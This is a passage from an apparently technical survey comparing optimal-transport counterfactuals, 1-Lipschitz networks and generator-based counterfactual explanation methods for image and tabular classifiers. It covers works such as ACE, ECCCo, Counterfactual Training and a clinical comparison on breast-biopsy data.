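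Nobody appears to have tested whether these images help people predict or correct a network. Fel, a co-author of the experiments, reports in his thesis that saliency maps and similar methods helped real users identify biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. Those methods show where a network is sensitive. Images that show what change would alter the classification might help more.

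### Comparing the gradient with a transport plan

The most direct test would be to compute a transport plan separately and measure the angle between the gradient at each input and the direction to that input's partner under the plan. Nobody seems to have done this for image classifiers trained on the transport objective. Serrurier and colleagues illustrate the theorems with two classes shaped like concentric snowflakes, where steps along the gradient end on the learned boundary. This supports the result about the boundary. They also interpret the steps as transport directions, but they rely on the theorem for this, since the figure does not include a separately computed plan.

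The closest measurements come from Korotin and colleagues, who built artificial pairs of distributions with known transport directions. They report the cosine between the learned and true gradients, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. In up to 128 dimensions, networks with orthonormal layers and sorting units, essentially the design of transport-trained networks, did about as well as networks with a gradient penalty. They did not test that design on images because its inventors had not made a convolutional version available. On images of faces, networks with the gradient penalty reached a cosine above 0.9, or an angle of less than 26 degrees. These results make the theory's central claim more credible, but the training objective had no hinge term, and the second distribution consisted of artificially moved images instead of a real class.

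Computing the plan from a sample of photographs might not settle the question. When Korotin and colleagues computed exact plans between batches of samples, the resulting gradient was almost perpendicular to the true one in high dimensions. This method did better on their image pairs, but a large measured angle could still come from an error in the plan rather than the network.

### 1-Lipschitz networks in 2025 and 2026

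Recent work on 1-Lipschitz networks mostly aims at guarantees against attacks. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and would provably still classify correctly after any change up to a given length. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with up to two billion parameters on ImageNet. For changes up to length 36/255, or about 0.14, their best network had a certified accuracy of 41.2 per cent and an ordinary accuracy of 57.0 per cent, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 52.3 per cent for the best earlier network in their comparison. For changes up to length 1, their best figures were 22.4 per cent certified and 41.0 per cent ordinary accuracy.

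Serrurier and colleagues' accuracy of 67 to 70 per cent looks better, but they give no certified accuracy for ImageNet, and it would probably be low because their margin is tiny. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 spread evenly over a whole photograph is invisible. Even the networks that Hu and colleagues tuned for robustness are therefore far from guaranteeing that only a visible change can alter their answers.

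A limit on the slope does not by itself make a classifier inaccurate. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) found that a 1-Lipschitz network was much less accurate than one whose score could be up to 32 times as steep. Yet dividing the second network's scores by 32 makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any decision. The networks differ in accuracy because cross-entropy rewards large differences between scores, and when the slope limit is low, large differences require boundaries far from the training images.

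Chiron and colleagues, including Serrurier, used cross-entropy with an adjustable margin instead of the transport objective. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, including Mamalet and Serrurier, 2025) also used cross-entropy. Better accuracy in these newer networks is therefore little evidence of whether their gradients follow a transport plan.

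Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, which provide part of what the theory predicts without using transport. The classifier's score equals the distance to the boundary by design, so one step along the gradient reaches the nearest boundary point, but nothing links that point to a partner in the other class. Brau and colleagues also note that attention layers, which most large language and vision models use, are not Lipschitz, and that nobody has certified a transformer for changes as large as those convolutional networks can withstand. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the explanation experiments on transport-trained networks.

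## Whether each kind explains the classifier or the data

Suppose a hospital in the blood pressure and age example replaces the best classifier with the weaker one that uses only blood pressure. The share of wrong diagnoses rises from about one in twenty to about one in six. But nobody's transport counterfactual changes, because the transport plan pairs healthy people with ill people by their true labels and does not use a classifier.

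The main objection to transport counterfactuals is that they explain the data rather than the classifier. An explanation of a classifier must depend on that classifier, and a transport plan between labelled classes does not.

One could pair the inputs by the classifier's predictions instead of their true labels. The plan would then depend on the classifier, but only through its decisions on the sample. Two classifiers that label the sample identically would have the same plan, however much their boundaries differ elsewhere. The scores x₁ and x₁ + 5x₂ from the discussion of adversarial training would get identical explanations, although the second's boundary is much closer to the data.

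Some researchers who build such explanations for medical data accept the objection, and others see independence from the classifier as an advantage. In *Pathology Transport*, Kumar (2026) writes that his transport-based view explains the geometry that separates health from disease in the data. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) recommends leaving the classifier out, because a search guided by a classifier inherits its biases.

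He and Gori also start from two labelled sets of images, but they do not use a transport plan. Their generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. A second network splits each code into a part that both classes share and a part specific to the class. They train this network until the shared part no longer reveals the class. To make a counterfactual, they keep an image's shared part and exchange the class-specific part. A separately trained classifier assigned the intended class to 91 per cent of the altered brain scans, 98 per cent of the blood cells and 86 per cent of the retinal scans.

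Those figures suggest that the images resemble the other class, but they do not show that the images explain a classifier. For debugging, insensitivity to the classifier's biases is a defect. Suppose one scanner prints a mark on its images, and the hospital used it mostly for patients with tumours. The mark then differs between the classes just as the tumours do, so exchanging the class-specific part may change both. An engineer cannot tell from the altered image whether the classifier relies on the mark or the tumour, because the image is the same in either case.

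### Running the classifier on the pairs

One reply is to use the plan as a source of test cases, as FlipTest does. We run the classifier on an input, on its partner and on points between them. In the blood pressure and age example, the average healthy person is at (0, 0), and both of the hospital's classifiers change their answer when blood pressure rises by 1. An older healthy person at (0.8, 1) has a partner at (2.8, 1). For this person, the weaker classifier changes its answer after a rise of 0.2, and the best one after a rise of 1. Together, the two tests show that the best classifier takes age into account, even though the two people in each pair are the same age.

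When partners differ in several features, we can copy the differences one at a time to see which are enough to change the decision. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* describes an earlier method that does this with images, by copying regions from a picture of another class into the original. Suppose the plan pairs the loan applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £15,000 with a borrower who earns £50,000 and owes £12,000. If we copy only the partner's debt, the applicant's score is −6.6 and the bank still refuses. If we copy only the partner's income, the score is 3 and the bank lends.

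Anyone who gives this reply accepts most of the objection. Everything we learned about the bank came from running its formula, and we used the plan only to choose the inputs. Comparing the applicant with any other borrower would also have given us true statements about the formula, though perhaps less useful ones if the two had little in common. The tests also stay on routes between real people, so they would never show that lowering the age on the form by 1.25 is enough to flip the best classifier's diagnosis of the average healthy person.

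### Building the plan into the classifier

The other reply is to train the classifier so that its gradient points along a transport plan, which is the aim of transport-trained networks. The explanation then comes from the classifier and also gives some information about the data.

But this does not help an engineer whose ordinary network is already in use. It also makes the explanation depend on how well training went. Reading the gradient as a transport direction is an additional claim about the data, and it has to be tested. Even after ideal training, the hinge term can make the plan differ from the one between the original classes.

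### True of the classifier, but of little use

By contrast, local counterfactuals depend on the classifier and describe it correctly, but may not give a person any usable information. For example, it may be true that a network would have classified an image as an 8 if its 784 pixels had changed by specific amounts, but no one can act on that. The same problem arises with tabular data, where a 22-year-old who was refused a loan gains little from learning that the bank lends to 40-year-olds.

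In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2021), Elliott, Law and Russell point out that the smallest edit that stops a network from classifying a picture as "bird" in practice alters pixels all over the picture, not just the bird as one might hope. One cause they consider is that sensitivity can multiply from layer to layer, so a small change to the input becomes a large change in later layers.

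Their remedy needs no model of realistic images. They search for a small change that flips the answer, as usual, but add a penalty on how much the change alters the activity of the network's inner layers. This discourages changes that grow as they pass through the network. The remaining changes are still invisible, so the researchers display their size as a heat map, which now concentrates on the object. In a test of whether the map's highest point falls on the right object, the success rate rose from 83.4 per cent without the penalty to 85.1 per cent with the best choice of layers. On resized images, it rose from 87.1 to 90.8 per cent. These gains are modest, and reporting the best choice of layers makes them look larger. The heat map also shows where the network is sensitive, but not what would have to be there instead to change the answer.

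Most researchers have looked for counterfactuals that a person can recognise, which requires some account of what real inputs look like. Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) build this requirement into their definition of a counterfactual in *Generative Example-Based Explanations*. Counterfactuals and adversarial examples are both close to the original input, and the classifier gives both the target label. They differ only in their probability under the distribution of real data, which must be high for a counterfactual and low for an adversarial example.

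Freiesleben instead requires an adversarial example to be misclassified. If a network labels an ordinary photograph of an unsmiling person "smiling", the photograph is a counterfactual for Vaeth and colleagues and an adversarial example for Freiesleben. Vaeth and colleagues require the picture to be realistic, but it need not be typical of the target class, so their condition does not guarantee a plausible counterfactual. Because the true distribution of photographs is unknown, they replace it with one that a generator has learned, so whether an image counts as an explanation depends partly on the generator.

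### Searching through a generator

*LeapFactual* (2025) distinguishes two ways of combining a generator with a classifier. One is to place the generator in front of the classifier and search for a latent code whose image the classifier puts in the desired class. The other is to train the generator on the classifier's outputs to produce images that the classifier would put in a given class. If the classifier is accurate, its outputs are nearly the same as the true labels, so a generator trained on them will mostly learn how the true classes differ. A transport plan between predicted classes has the same weakness.

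Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, place the generator in front. They find the latent code z that best reproduces the original image, then repeatedly change it by

z ← z + η∇f(G(z)),

where G(z) is the generated image, η is a small step size, and the gradient is taken with respect to z. They stop when the score reaches a chosen target. This is an ordinary attack, except that it changes the code instead of the pixels. Their search has no penalty for distance and relies on starting at the original and stopping early.

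Suppose the generator maps two latent coordinates (z₁, z₂) to the features (x₁, x₂) = (3z₁, z₂), and the classifier's score is x₁ + x₂, which weights the two features equally. The gradient of the score with respect to the latent coordinates is (3, 1), and a step in that direction changes the features in the ratio 9 to 1. A viewer would conclude that the first feature matters far more to the classifier, but the imbalance comes entirely from the generator.

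A generator can also completely hide a difference between classifiers. If it produces only the points (z, 0), the scores x₁ and x₁ + 5x₂ give identical counterfactuals, because the generator can't change x₂, which affects only the second score. So the generator determines which changes are possible and how strongly to weight them, while the classifier determines the direction to take among those changes and when to stop.

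The results on handwritten digits look sensible. In one example, the network had classified a 6 as a 0, and the search lengthened the stroke at the top left until the network classified it as a 6. For celebrity photographs, Goldwasser and Hooker also listed what had changed, using separate models to detect features such as glasses or lipstick. Averages over 100 counterfactuals per classifier showed that the classifiers for youth, attractiveness and gender associated make-up, lipstick and arched eyebrows with being young, attractive and female.

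Goldwasser and Hooker interpret these lists as the features that drive the predictions. The lists cannot establish that, because make-up and apparent age probably go together in celebrity photographs, and a generator trained on those photographs may change both even when the classifier responds to only one. Adding lipstick to a face and changing nothing else would be a more direct test. They acknowledge that their counterfactuals are only as good as the generator. For some faces, even the unmodified reconstruction differed from the original in profile, eyes or hair. In one case the search shortened a person's hair, but the list omitted this change because the dataset has no label for hair length.

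### Filtering an attack

*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images step by step. The method, ACE, adds some noise to the picture and uses the diffusion model to remove it, which also removes the faint patterns that ordinary attacks rely on. An attack then changes the original picture until the classifier assigns the desired class to the cleaned version. Because the changes have to survive the cleaning, they tend to be visible to a person.

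The cleaning could also alter a person's hair when the aim was to change their smile. ACE therefore compares the result with the original, marks the areas that changed most, and restores everything outside them. Within those areas, the diffusion model redraws the details, so a viewer still can't tell which details the classifier needed. On a set of celebrity faces, the classifier gave the desired answer about smiling for 99.9 per cent of the finished images. On ImageNet, the rate ranged from 47 per cent for changes between zebras and sorrel horses to 97 per cent for changes between two breeds of cat.

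Jeanneret and colleagues then used real photographs to test what their counterfactuals suggested about the classifier. Many of the images that turned "young" into "old" showed a frown, so they photographed a person with and without one in the same scene. The frown changed the classifier's answer. The smile counterfactuals suggested that the classifier relied on high cheekbones and red cheeks, and it did label an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling. Red make-up made it more confident. These findings do not depend on the diffusion model, because the test pictures came from a camera. The tests used very few people, but other work on generated counterfactuals would do well to copy the method of treating a generated image as a hypothesis about the classifier and checking it separately.

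### When a plausible picture misleads

A counterfactual image can be realistic without showing what the classifier relies on. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) lists ACE among several methods that keep their images realistic but don't ensure that the classifier responds robustly to the change. These methods can therefore produce any realistic change that flips the classifier's answer, including an incidental one. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that it can be hard to tell whether a generated image reflects the decision boundary, what the generator has learned about typical images, or a chance result of the search.

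Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) give the clearest example in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. They trained a simple network on handwritten digits and used three methods to turn the same 9 into a 7. Wachter's method returned an image almost identical to the original 9. A method by Schut and colleagues, which looks for inputs on which the network is confident, returned something like a typical adversarial example. REVISE, which searches through a generator, returned a much more convincing 7. The network classified all three images as a 7 with high probability.

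Each picture is faithful in the narrow sense that the network does give that answer for it. But the convincing 7 leads people to infer that the network needs to find the shape of a 7 before it answers "7". The network also answers "7" for the almost unchanged 9, which refutes that inference. Someone shown only the REVISE picture would think the network is better than it is.

Altmeyer and colleagues define a faithful counterfactual more strictly, as one drawn from the inputs that the classifier has learned to associate with the target class. A plausible counterfactual is one drawn from the real inputs of that class. To estimate the distribution the classifier has learned, they treat an input as more probable the higher its score for the class. They start from random inputs, repeatedly move them towards higher scores with some noise, and measure how far a counterfactual is from the resulting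 inputs. Their search method, ECCCo, adds a reward for a high class score and a penalty if the classifier can't narrow its answer down to one label. Its counterfactuals should then be plausible only if the classifier has learned what the class looks like.

This captures something that flipping a prediction does not, but the classifier's behaviour does not fully determine the distribution. As noted in the discussion of gradients, adding the same function of the input to every class score changes no probability or decision, but it does change which inputs have high scores. Two classifiers with identical probabilities and decisions can therefore have different "faithful" counterfactuals under this definition. For some classifiers, the distribution does not exist. The simple bank's score rises without limit as income grows, so there is no most typical successful applicant unless income is capped.

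The word "faithful" causes further confusion because some authors include realism in it. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) calls a counterfactual faithful if it is realistic, if similar realistic images also get the new label, and if the change is nearly perpendicular to the decision boundary. These requirements can conflict. If the classifier's score is x₁ + 5x₂ and all real inputs lie on the line x₂ = 0, a realistic change has to follow that line, which is 79 degrees from the perpendicular to the boundary.

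The same work also checks whether a counterfactual flips the prediction of a retrained copy of the network. This helps identify patterns that any such network would tend to learn from the data. But an engineer about to deploy a network would also want to know about flaws that only that network has.

### Changing the classifier instead

In *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026), the counterfactual search becomes part of training. In each round, the training program takes some inputs, picks a target class for each at random and searches for counterfactuals. It then adjusts the classifier in three ways at once:

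- It improves the classification of the ordinary training data, as usual.
- It raises the target-class score of real members of the class and lowers that of the counterfactuals. This pressure weakens as the counterfactuals come to resemble real members.
- It takes inputs from early in each search, when they have changed only slightly, and trains the classifier to keep their original label. This is a form of adversarial training that uses by-products of the search.

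When the program compares counterfactuals with real cases, it ignores differences in features that people cannot change, such as age. The counterfactuals then have to become realistic through changes to other features, which should make the classifier less sensitive to age.

The researchers got the best results with ECCCo as the search method. ECCCo needs no separate generator, so the trained classifier can supply its own counterfactuals. The data affect these counterfactuals only through the classifier, so a plausible one is evidence of what the classifier has learned. REVISE worked less well, presumably because its counterfactuals depend partly on its generator and so give less useful feedback about the classifier.

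On seven of nine datasets, counterfactuals were closer to real members of the target class than with conventional training. The average distance fell by 59 per cent on artificial data of concentric circles, by 10 to 11 per cent on three tables of real data, and by 6 per cent on handwritten digits. The figure of up to 90 per cent in the paper's introduction comes from a different measure on the circles. Searches reached the target class less often on some datasets, with the share falling from 99 to 68 per cent on the Adult income data and from 100 to 72 per cent on credit-card defaults. Altmeyer and colleagues expect this because the training removes unrealistic counterfactuals that need only small changes to the input, and they say that longer searches would succeed more often.

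Protecting features had mixed results. On one credit dataset, the changes needed to flip a decision without altering age became 66 per cent smaller, but on a dataset of credit-card defaults they became 18 per cent larger. The proof that protection makes a classifier less sensitive to a feature assumes that features are uncorrelated within each class. This assumption excludes suppressor variables, such as age in the blood-pressure example, and a classifier that ignores them becomes less accurate.

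Like transport-trained networks, counterfactual training doesn't explain the classifier that a bank already has. It can be applied late in training, but it produces a different classifier, whose counterfactuals don't show why the old one refused an applicant. Altmeyer and colleagues also warn that a lender could misuse it by steering explanations towards features that some groups find harder to change than others.

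### A comparison on clinical data

Kumar's August 2026 preprint is one of the few works to compare a transport method with a local one on the same cases. The data are 30 measurements of cell nuclei from each of 569 breast biopsies. Kumar trained a network that can produce a malignant counterpart for any benign case. He drew small batches from both classes, paired the cases to minimize the total squared distance between partners, and trained the network to move each benign case straight towards its malignant partner.

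He compared these counterparts with those from Wachter's method and from a constant shift, which adds the difference between the class means to every case. He used a separate classifier to check whether the prediction flipped.

| Method | Predictions flipped | Average size of change | Features changed | Distance to nearest real malignant case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport flow | 85% | 8.94 | 26 | 3.94 |
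| Wachter's method | 85% | 1.93 | 16 | 3.35 |
| Constant shift | 100% | 6.14 | 25 | 2.99 |

The last column shows that the transport counterfactuals were further from real malignant cases than those of a method that ignores the data. This is surprising because the usual argument for transport is that its counterfactuals resemble real members of the other class. An exact plan between the recorded cases would have a distance of zero, because every partner would be a real case. The flow had evidently not learned to reproduce the malignant class. The measure also gives shorter distances for points near the middle of a class, where neighbours are close, which helps the constant shift. Kumar does not give the typical distance between neighbouring real malignant cases, which is needed to judge whether 3.94 is large.

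The sizes of the changes are hard to compare directly. Any plan that carries the benign class exactly onto the malignant one has an average displacement equal to the constant shift, so the average size of its changes can't be smaller than 6.14. Wachter's method stops near the decision boundary, so it doesn't have to move points that far. If the classifier was linear, as Kumar's discussion suggests, an exact step past the boundary would flip every prediction, so the method's 15 per cent failure rate presumably comes from the search settings.

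Elsewhere in the preprint, the same flow has a success rate of 84.1 per cent, an average change of 9.57 and a distance of 4.42. The flow's two reported distances differ by 0.48, which is almost as large as its disadvantage against Wachter's method, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain. The flow tailored its changes to each patient, whereas the constant shift is the same for everyone. Tailoring is an advantage only if the changes are right, which the comparison does not test.

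Kumar also trained flows between 28-by-28-pixel chest X-rays of normal lungs and of lungs with pneumonia. A heat map of what the flow would change to make a lung normal looked convincing. To test it, he added soft bright spots to 200 images of normal lungs and checked whether the map's highest point fell on the spot. It did 17 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for a random map and 57 per cent for Grad-CAM, which computes its heat map from the inner layers of a classifier. The flow had shifted the brightness of the whole lung instead of removing the spot.

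This result counts against the transport map even as an explanation of the data, since the location of a lesion depends on the patient, not the classifier. The test was hard, though, because a normal lung with an artificial spot belongs to neither of the classes on which Kumar trained the flow. He did not report how the transport map performed on real lesions. On those, a different method that had done well with artificial spots fell to 11 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a random map and 30 per cent for Grad-CAM.

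Kumar carried out this small study alone, with one cohort of patients, tiny images and networks that he trained in minutes, and he doesn't claim to outperform simpler methods. The study shows that a transport flow can produce implausible counterfactuals and attractive but uninformative heat maps, so anyone who uses one has to check both. It is too limited to show that transport counterfactuals are worse than local ones in general.

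### What each use calls for

Debugging requires an explanation that changes when the classifier does. An adversarial example is useful here because it exposes a weakness, and filtering it out for looking unrealistic would hide the fault. A generator can help an engineer find larger weaknesses that people can describe, such as the reliance on cheekbones, if the engineer then tests the suspected feature on real inputs. Transport partners can serve as test cases in the same way.

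A person contesting a decision also needs a true statement about the classifier that made it, even if the counterfactual is implausible. If changing only the recorded race would have reversed a refusal, the applicant has a reason to object, even if no real applicant has that combination of features. A method restricted to realistic results might change income and address along with race, which would hide the fact that changing race alone was enough. But a bank can usually choose among many counterfactuals, and may prefer one that leaves an embarrassing feature such as race unchanged. Letting applicants name the changes they want the bank to test would be fairer. A transport partner who repaid a loan does not give the applicant grounds to object, because someone else's repayment does not show how the bank's classifier treats applications.

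Advice on what to change is more demanding. The change has to be possible and has to flip the decision, and often it should also improve the outcome the classifier is meant to predict. In Jeanneret and colleagues' photographs, frowning changed a person's predicted age without changing their real age. Sometimes only the prediction matters. In another of their examples, a photo booth rejects someone's passport picture, and that person only wants the next one accepted. But a borrower who gets a loan by meeting the formula's criteria and then can't repay it may be worse off than before.

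Plausibility helps with this but does not settle it. Altmeyer and colleagues want refused applicants who follow the advice to end up with profiles like those of people who repaid. But a similar profile does not guarantee repayment, because the recorded features may only be correlated with whatever made those people reliable. To find out whether a change would help a particular applicant repay, we need a causal model or evidence from people who made that change.

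Transport plans do not depend on the classifier, which makes them poor explanations of it but better suited to learning how two classes differ. A doctor who wants to know how ill people differ from healthy people of the same age does not need the classifier's correction terms. In the example of blood pressure and age, the plan correctly shows that ill people have higher blood pressure and do not differ in age, while the smallest change that flips the best classifier's prediction suggests that ill people are younger.
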